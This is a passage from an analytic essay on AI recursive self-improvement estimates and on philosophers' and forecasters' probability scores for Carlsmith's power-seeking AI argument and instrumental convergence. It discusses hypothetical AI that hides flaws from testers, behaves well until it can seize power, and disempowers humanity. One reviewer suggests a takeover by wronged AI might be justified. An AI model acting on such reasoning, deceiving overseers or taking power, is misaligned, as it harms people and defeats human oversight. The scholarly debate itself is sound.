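Now suppose AI systems do all the research and effort rises in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(a − b). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long.

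The table sets a = 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort each doubling needs to keep pace with the last | 74% | 100% | 130% |
| Eleventh doubling, if effort stays constant | 256 years | 1,024 years | 4,096 years |
| Eleventh doubling, if effort rises in step with A | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings, if effort rises in step with A | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

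Ideas get much harder to find in all three columns, and with constant effort progress would practically stop. But at b = 0.8, difficulty rises by only 74% each time effort doubles, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. All the doublings together take no more than about 93 months, however many there are. This implies infinite growth in a finite time, which isn't realistic, but the thousandfold increase comes well before that point. At b = 1.2, difficulty rises faster than effort, and progress slows.

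Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.2. AI software may be harder to improve, so researchers need to measure the rate for AI research itself.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = a/b, called the returns to research. If doubling research effort eventually doubles software quality, r is 1, and if it quadruples quality, r is 2. The first and last columns of the table have r = 1.25 and r = 0.83. When effort rises in proportion to quality, growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

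Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, claim that the evidence favours acceleration. They think feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are less sure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, they estimate r in two ways.

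They first used the number of published papers as a measure of effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was very large and the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

Their other method used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. When progress is steady, growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. They estimated that software efficiency was tripling every year, while OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and labour the rest. Expressed as continuous growth rates, this gives:

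r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Ho and Whitfill don't have much confidence in any of these numbers. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature largely from computer vision. Counting only the inputs of AI companies leaves out academic inputs, which have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

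The formula may also fail in an intelligence explosion, which would multiply inputs by orders of magnitude. Economists developed it for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Another problem is that most of these models describe AI systems becoming more numerous, whereas Thorstad disputes the claim that they will become more intelligent. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little. Ho and Whitfill point out that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. A more intelligent researcher might be worth far more than several ordinary ones, which would raise r. But if output is also measured as intelligence, r might fall, because intelligence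 has plausibly grown much more slowly than software efficiency.

### Whether computing power limits research

In the worked cases, research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to train experimental models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run but doesn't increase the number of chips available for their experiments.

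Ho and Whitfill calculate the effect of this using a standard assumption, the Cobb–Douglas function. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, research effort is proportional to labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3). If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, effort rises by only 26%. This is equivalent to dividing r by three, which brings all of their estimates below 1. In the table's favourable case, b = 0.8, each doubling would now take 38% longer than the one before instead of less time, and the eleventh would take about 25 years instead of three months.

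The Cobb–Douglas function still lets extra labour partly make up for missing chips. If sustained progress strictly requires both, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing, and a software explosion cannot happen whatever the value of r. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, a shortage of chips limits progress much less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could test this by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

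Companies can also buy more chips. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models, and it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. However, they expect it to be slower than the software loop, and public opposition or a shortage of electricity or capital could stop it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

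### Is AI already speeding up its own progress enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's AI already satisfies the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI systems make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. the returns to research, r;
2. the gain in research effort from each extra point of AI capability;
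3. the gain in capability from better software.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They take the third quantity from Epoch's data, assuming that multiplying software efficiency raises capability as much as multiplying training computing power by the same factor. Doubling software efficiency then raises the index by about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by e, or about 2.72, raises it by 6.5. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7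 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

The real gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, and the paper argues that even this is too high, because the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

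However, the gain per point may have been higher in the last few points than the average over all 16. If AI gave no help during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those eight added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising, and say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

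The result is also sensitive to r. Published estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If progress were tenfold and research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% that the staff estimate implies.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a discussion of these limits by two of the authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. So the best available calculation gives no sign that an explosion has started. This fits Thorstad's complaint that the growth claims lack support, but it isn't the positive evidence he would need to call an explosion improbable. In a 2025 METR forecasting study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that growth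 in effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would triple by 2029.

### Why an acceleration might stop early

Even if AI passed the threshold, going from human-level intelligence to 100 or 1,000 times that level would take seven to ten doublings, and the three quantities could change along the way.

A bottleneck could stop growth. If two processes each use half the resources needed to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, and progress then stops until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low ceiling on improvement would have the same effect. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its full efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

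Several AI researchers have remarked that AI agents can now contribute to advanced research, but only by picking low-hanging fruit. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model an agent as a robot helping to pick apples. METR has tested whether agents can find harder improvements, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. METR estimated that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each and started them from a version that people had already highly optimised. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. A contest on a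 small model is a limited test, but a useful one, because runaway growth would require AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones had gone.

An acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of skills. Work on software efficiency gets quick, clear feedback because a program can measure the result. AI could become extremely good at such work, and at much of mathematics and coding, while improving slowly at tasks that are harder to check. Software efficiency would then accelerate, but the singularity hypothesis would still be false because it concerns general intelligence. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

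### Thorstad's request for a metric

Thorstad argued that exponentially growing computing power brings only linear gains in performance. He anticipated the objection that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor measures of intelligence. He asked anyone who thought so for a metric that consistently rises exponentially, and said nobody had yet offered a plausible one.

METR did so in 2025, the year after his article appeared online. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent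 models by up to 20%, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The trend is certainly exponential, and the shorter recent doubling time suggests that growth may even have been faster than exponential. But it's much less clear that the horizon measures intelligence. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps can complete a chain of about 69 steps half the time. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, the chain can be a hundred times as long, although the model's accuracy on single steps has only risen from 99% to 99.99%. A person who became that much more careful would be far more useful, but few people would call them a hundred times as intelligent.

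The horizon's growth also depends on growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that software efficiency triples every year, so effective computing power grows 12- to 15-fold a year. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows 17-fold a year. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires 80% success, or about sevenfold growth a year. The horizon has therefore risen roughly in proportion to effective computing power. This is better than the linear gains Thorstad described and meets his challenge as he worded it, but it doesn't show that growth would continue if the inputs stopped growing.

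The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a different pattern over the same period, with progress speeding up once, in 2024, and staying close to linear since. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In September 2026, using newer data, it put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

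Growing inputs can account for all of the rise. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, growth in training computing power should add 9 to 10.5 points a year and better software about 7, for a total of 16 to 17.5, slightly more than the actual rise. The actual rise also counts against the tenfold estimate of software progress, which would imply a total of about 25 points a year if the other figures are right.

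Yet Cunningham and colleagues make the index exponential for their calculation by defining capability as e raised to the power of the score. Taken literally, this means that AI becomes about three million times as capable every year. The choice of scale does not affect the calculation, because if capability is stretched, each unit of it adds proportionately less to research, and the product of the three quantities stays the same. An index that rises linearly can rise exponentially on another scale, as chess ratings can, so Thorstad's request for exponential growth is too easy to satisfy. The better question is whether progress would accelerate with constant inputs.

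In a footnote, Thorstad suggests a possible measure of intelligence from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and has published a set of abstract puzzles to test it. The first version of the test is no longer much use for tracking growth, because the leading models have almost reached the maximum score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%.

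### What the AI companies report

The most direct evidence about feedback should come from companies that use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves in 2021 to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the same report, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding agent, and each person produces eight times as much code. In a comparison of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

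OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth a day by late August. The steepest part of the rise began in late July, which Willison guesses is when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

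These numbers are good evidence that AI researchers find AI useful, but they measure code and spending, not research progress. The eightfold increase in code may include many routine changes that nobody would previously have bothered to make. Even if research effort did rise eightfold, spreading the gain over the 16 index points used earlier would give about 13% per point, a little below the threshold. Spending rose 100-fold from a very low starting point, so we can infer little from the rise about the value of the last dollar spent, although companies presumably wouldn't keep spending more if they got nothing for it.

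If AI were already accelerating progress, the capabilities index should eventually rise faster. It kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year while Anthropic's code output multiplied, even though staff, chips and AI assistance were all growing, which is consistent with steeply diminishing returns. But new models take months to develop, so an index compiled at the start of September 2026 could reflect very little of the surge in AI use that began at OpenAI in late July.

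## How philosophers scored the power-seeking report

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on runaway self-improvement. He assigned a credence to each of his six premises, so people who disagree with him can say exactly which premises they would score differently.

### From six credences to 5%

Each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold. Carlsmith gives possibility 65% and incentives 80%, which multiply to 52%. Alignment difficulty (40%) lowers this to 20.8%, power-seeking (65%) to 13.5%, disempowerment (40%) to 5.4%, and catastrophe (95%) to 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled", for cases in which AI seeks power without all the premises holding, for example because somebody built the systems out of scientific curiosity.

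Carlsmith could draw on other people's forecasts for the possibility premise. Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolates from machine learning trends using the human brain as a yardstick, produced a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. In April 2021, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a median probability of 54% that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 were less consistent. Depending on the wording, they gave a chance of over 30% or over 50% that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but a chance of only 3% or 10% that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith gives the survey little weight because of this inconsistency. He can imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thinks a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

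Carlsmith gives incentives 80% because many of the tasks people want done seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. Developers might also end up with systems that have these abilities because the best available methods produce them. He compares this to a market where manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones, because nobody can make any other kind. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do the same work without planning, and Carlsmith distrusts his own intuitions about what a task requires.

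He gives alignment difficulty 40%, the estimate he is least sure about. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and they can control some of those situations and limit what the system is able to do. Training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe might help a lot. Testing should also reveal many problems before release, unless a system hides them, which it would do only if it cared about being released and expected to gain enough from it. However, developers might misjudge a profitable system, or release it under competitive pressure despite their doubts.

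Carlsmith gives a 65% chance of power-seeking that causes damage on a trillion-dollar scale if the first three premises hold, because somebody would then probably be building dangerous systems that look attractive to use. He expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to act on them. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and expects the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest.

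He puts the probability of disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the loss of all human power. A machine that outperforms the best individual people may not outperform large organisations with good technology, including AI on their side. People have also limited dangerous or objectionable technologies before. The United States cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and nearly everyone has refrained from human cloning. However, a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release and seize power only when resistance had become ineffective, leaving people without the warnings they needed.

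Carlsmith gives the catastrophe premise 95% but admits, "I haven't thought about this one very much". He considers the possibility that AI systems would use their power to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on similar goals, but he doesn't find the reasons for this reassuring.

### What the numbers rest on

Only the first of the six figures draws on anyone else's quantitative forecasts, and those forecasts concern slightly different systems from the ones in Carlsmith's premise. He based the other five on qualitative arguments, and the percentages express his resulting confidence. Carlsmith says the premises are too imprecise for the kind of forecast a prediction market could settle, and that he uses numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" makes it harder to see where people disagree. Replying to a reader's comment, he said he had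 not tried to lower his estimate to avoid looking alarmist or to raise it out of caution.

Small changes in six such numbers can greatly change their product. When Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022, he gave a new total in his note, but no new figures for the premises. He could have reached that total by raising only his credence in alignment difficulty, from 40% to about 78%, which would be a major change of mind. He could also have multiplied each of the first five credences by 1.14, so that 40% became 46%, 65% became 74% and 80% became 91%. Few people could say confidently whether their credence in such a claim is 40% or 46%. We can therefore infer little from the doubling about what new evidence, if any, he had found.

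Carlsmith published a newer version of the argument in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (*Carlsmith CV*). Thorstad, who co-edited that volume, treats both versions as statements of the argument he rejects in his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence.

### Four philosophers' scores

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, asked for reviews of a draft and published twelve of them with his replies. It approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with him, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also invited reviews from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The reviewers are therefore not a representative sample of philosophers or any other group.

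The reviewers' numbers are also no more carefully derived than Carlsmith's. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked them for rough subjective probabilities and said short answers were fine.

Four of the twelve were the academic philosophers David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein. The table gives their credences beside Carlsmith's original ones. The last row is calculated from the others without the possibility premise, so it gives the risk if the systems in question become possible by 2070.

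| | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Wallace | Tarsney | Levinstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 75% | 10% | 55% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | none given | 80% | 90% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.00002% | 2% | 3.5% | 12% |
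| Overall, if the systems become possible | 8% | 0.00003% | 17% | 6% | 15% |

Levinstein's total is 600,000 times Thorstad's and more than twice Carlsmith's. Carlsmith got a range of 1% to 40% from plausible low and high inputs. The totals from Wallace, Tarsney and Levinstein all fall within that range, but Thorstad's is 50,000 times smaller than its lower end.

Combining the four into a single philosophers' estimate would be misleading, because the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. Their ordinary average is 4.4%, very close to Carlsmith's figure, but their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.2%. Levinstein's estimate accounts for most of the ordinary average, while Thorstad's pulls the geometric mean far down. The other reviewers disagreed just as much. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence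 Research Institute gave more than 77%.

#### Wallace

Wallace's overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but only because he thinks the systems will probably take longer to arrive. If they become possible by 2070, his credences imply a 17% chance that humanity is permanently disempowered, about twice Carlsmith's figure. He thinks misaligned systems, once released, would very likely do enormous damage, and he is less confident than Carlsmith that people would then regain control.

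Wallace's 10% credence that the relevant AI systems will be possible by 2070 is at the edge of what Carlsmith considers reasonable, and it's harder to defend now than when he gave it. METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has grown from minutes to hours within a few years, and 2070 is still 44 years away. Replacing the 10% with Carlsmith's 65% and keeping Wallace's other credences gives an overall probability of existential catastrophe of 11%.

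Wallace's main objection is that understanding an AI's goals is probably closely connected with understanding how to make a strategically aware planner at all, and he doubts that people will give AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers would learn what they need to know for alignment while learning to build such systems.

Carlsmith is thinking mainly of methods like today's, in which developers search for a program that scores well on some test of its behaviour and do not directly control or understand its objectives. He grants that 50 years is a long time to improve on this. So far, though, developers have made their most capable planning systems by such training. This doesn't refute Wallace, since those systems may still lack something that only a better theory can supply. But if training alone turns out to be enough, Wallace's timelines are too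 long and he loses his main reason for optimism about alignment. He would then presumably have to raise his 30% for alignment difficulty.

#### Tarsney

Tarsney agrees with Carlsmith about incentives and is slightly more pessimistic about both alignment and disempowerment. But he puts the probability of failures on the trillion-dollar scale at 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. This difference is enough to explain why his total is lower than Carlsmith's. If he had used 65%, his total would be 5.7%.

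He also objects to the last premise. He thinks that in some scenarios where AI takes power from humanity, people should have given it that power. If the systems were conscious and had a fair claim to political rights, but people kept them in servitude, a takeover might correct an injustice, and the resulting future might not be worse.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He says that sophisticated AI systems may deserve moral concern, have just claims to rights and autonomy, and be entitled to share power. He worries about people losing power by accident, before they understand the choice well enough to make it. This is a good reason to avoid accidental disempowerment, but a weaker reason to think the outcome would be catastrophic, since something good can come about without anyone having chosen it wisely. The disagreement makes little difference to Tarsney's total, which would rise from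 3.5% to 4.2% if he raised his credence that disempowerment would be catastrophic from 80% to Carlsmith's 95%.

#### Levinstein

Levinstein raised several objections but gave the highest total of the four. He wanted more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, the advantages people might have apart from intelligence, and the possibility that people will voluntarily hand power to AI. He also pointed out that humans, the most intelligent agents we know, are not especially power-seeking.

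Some of these points lower the risk and others raise it. Aligned AI systems could help to contain misaligned ones, which would lower it. Carlsmith allows for this, and notes that people also have the advantage of infrastructure designed for human use. Voluntary transfers, on the other hand, would make it easier for AI to gain power. Carlsmith recognises that a misaligned system could rise largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. So someone could find serious gaps in the argument and still think the risk is higher than Carlsmith does.

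#### Thorstad

Thorstad asked for more clarity about what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness a system needs. He also wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that humanity would ever be permanently disempowered.

Carlsmith sets a fairly low standard for planning. A system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly, or if it does something close enough that assuming it plans this way predicts its behaviour correctly. It need not have simple or constant goals, or maximise any mathematical function. The standard for strategic awareness is higher. A system has it if it can answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person can, and uses the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans by this standard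 but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board.

These definitions help, but their boundaries remain vague, and Carlsmith names confusion about such concepts as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He also says he deliberately included weaker systems in the definition, some of which might not be threatening even in large numbers. This makes his possibility premise easier to satisfy, but it should also make readers less confident in the later premises.

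### Where Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree

Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, but they agree on more than that gap suggests. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that it will be possible to build the kind of AI the report describes, giving this a 75% chance. He doubts that AI could ever be thousands of times as intelligent as people, but he expects systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand power. He is also slightly more confident than Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

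Most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Thorstad's comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Carlsmith's credence is 400 times Thorstad's for the first and 80 times for the second, which together account for a factor of 32,000. The other four premises account for a factor of about 7. Carlsmith's credence is 4 times Thorstad's for incentives, 2.2 times for power-seeking, and slightly lower than Thorstad's for both possibility and catastrophe.

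The table shows what happens to Thorstad's total if he adopts some of Carlsmith's credences and keeps his own for the rest.

| Credences taken from Carlsmith | Thorstad's total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% |
| Incentives only | 0.00009% |
| Disempowerment only | 0.002% |
| Alignment difficulty only | 0.009% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 0.7% |
| Alignment difficulty, disempowerment and incentives | 2.8% |

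If Thorstad were persuaded both that alignment is hard and that misaligned AI could permanently defeat humanity, his estimate of the risk would rise from one in 4.5 million to about one in 140. That would still be a seventh of Carlsmith's estimate, but an observer might well place the two in the same school of thought. Neither change would be enough by itself. Persuading Thorstad only that alignment is hard would raise his estimate to just one in 11,000 or so.

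The two low credences are also very strong claims. Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty means that, once these systems are possible and people have strong incentives to build them, he puts the odds at 999 to 1 that making acceptably safe ones will not be much harder than making dangerous ones that look attractive. His 0.5% for disempowerment assumes that safe systems did prove much harder to make and that misaligned AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage. Even then, he gives humanity a 99.5% chance of avoiding a permanent loss of power.

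His request for a positive argument does not by itself justify numbers this low, because a reader who finds 40% unsupported may still have no reason to prefer 0.1% to 10%.

### "Exaggerating the risks"

Thorstad returned to the power-seeking report in 2023 in "Exaggerating the risks", a series of blog posts arguing that many published estimates of existential risk are too high. He began with climate change, particularly an estimate by Toby Ord, because he considers climate change one of the easiest existential risks to study empirically. He planned to apply lessons from that case to engineered pandemics and AI. In a comment written before the AI posts, he said that these topics need more care because "by construction it is harder to get evidence about such matters".

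In his posts on Carlsmith, Thorstad says evidence is missing for the claim that an agent would actually try to take power from humanity. He distinguishes this from the claim that power would help the agent achieve its goals, which he calls "a nearly trivial claim" for suitably sophisticated agents. Almost anyone, including a toddler or a toad, would be better able to get what they want if they controlled more resources, but it doesn't follow that toddlers are disposed to overthrow humanity. Thorstad says it would be disappointing if Carlsmith had argued mainly for the trivial claim, because the forecast of catastrophe depends on the other one.

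This precise objection explains his low credence in alignment being difficult better than a general distrust of forecasting would. If most planning systems had no inclination to seize power, building safe ones would not be much harder than building dangerous ones, and the premise would be false. We certainly can't take for granted that a system that wants something will fight for it.

Thorstad's charge of exaggeration is weaker in the series' posts on Carlsmith than in its posts on climate change. A critic of a climate risk estimate can cite measured temperatures and physical models, and can argue that extinction is unlikely even in the hottest plausible scenarios. For AI, Thorstad mostly points out that evidence is missing, which makes any precise figure hard to defend, including his own.

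### The superforecasters

Later in 2023, Open Philanthropy published a larger set of probability estimates. It had paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask nearly the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Their median estimates were 25% for power-seeking, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 40% and 95%. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, compared with his original 5%.

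Those figures would be inconsistent if they came from one person. The three medians multiply to 0.5%, so the total could not exceed 0.5% even if the first three premises were certain. But a group's median total need not equal the product of its medians for each premise. Suppose three people assess two premises. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and these multiply to 1%, but the median total is 9% because two of the three people have a total of 9%. The superforecasters may also have estimated the total directly. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat their medians as one coherent argument.

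In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product, 2.4%, is higher than the 1% partly because it covers another 130 years and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

The superforecasters support the view that Carlsmith's original figure was too high. Like Thorstad, they think disempowerment is much less likely than Carlsmith did, but they give it ten times the probability that Thorstad does, and their overall estimate is 50,000 times his. They put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the final premise, at only 40%, while Thorstad puts it at 98%.

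A good record on questions that resolve within a few years is some evidence of good judgement about 2070, but nobody has yet been able to test forecasters over such a long period. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view.

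## Whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power

Power helps with almost any goal. In his blog posts on Carlsmith, Thorstad objected to inferring from this that an AI with almost any goal would try to get power. In his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, he splits the reasoning into three claims, each stronger than the one before.

### From useful to catastrophic

- *Goal Realization.* There are things, such as power, that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
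- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis contains two claims, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, joined by the word "implying". Many later authors define the thesis as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

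Thorstad offers money as a counterexample. More of it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money to some extent, but few people seek wealth or power at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Most people would find such control unappealing even if they expected to succeed in gaining it.

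Each step therefore needs a further premise. To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, a defender has to show that AI systems will pursue goals consistently enough for the usefulness of power to affect what they do, and that nothing else they care about will give them a stronger reason not to seek it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires that they care so little about what happens to people that they would seek power even if doing so ruined humanity.

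Thorstad is right that a forecast of catastrophe needs more than Goal Realization, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. It covers a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* of the deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways. If only 1% of advanced systems are willing to disempower humanity, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false, but among 100 systems whose goals are independent of one another, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing. Some danger would therefore remain, though less than if most systems were willing, because any willing system would have to overcome both people and the other systems.

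### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses a similar example to show that an agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligence would have to give up much less to acquire wealth and technology. Gallow answers that what an agent would be giving up depends on what it wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. His answer is only partly convincing, because the risk of failure also discourages people from trying to become billionaires, and a more capable agent would fail less often whatever it wanted.

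Gallow then grants Bostrom two assumptions that he thinks people could fairly question. One is that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, has desires at all. The other is that unless somebody designs them carefully, we should treat Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He represents these desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes Sia wants more. His random draw meets three conditions:

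1. We expect Sia to want every outcome equally, on average.
2. The number for an outcome is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it.
3. Learning how much Sia wants some outcomes tells us nothing about how much it wants the others.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values Sia assigns to the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act makes each one. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one is hoarding resources and the other is fetching milk. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk.

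Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would have no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, which are four of the five items on Bostrom's list. He does find three other biases.

#### Leaving less to chance

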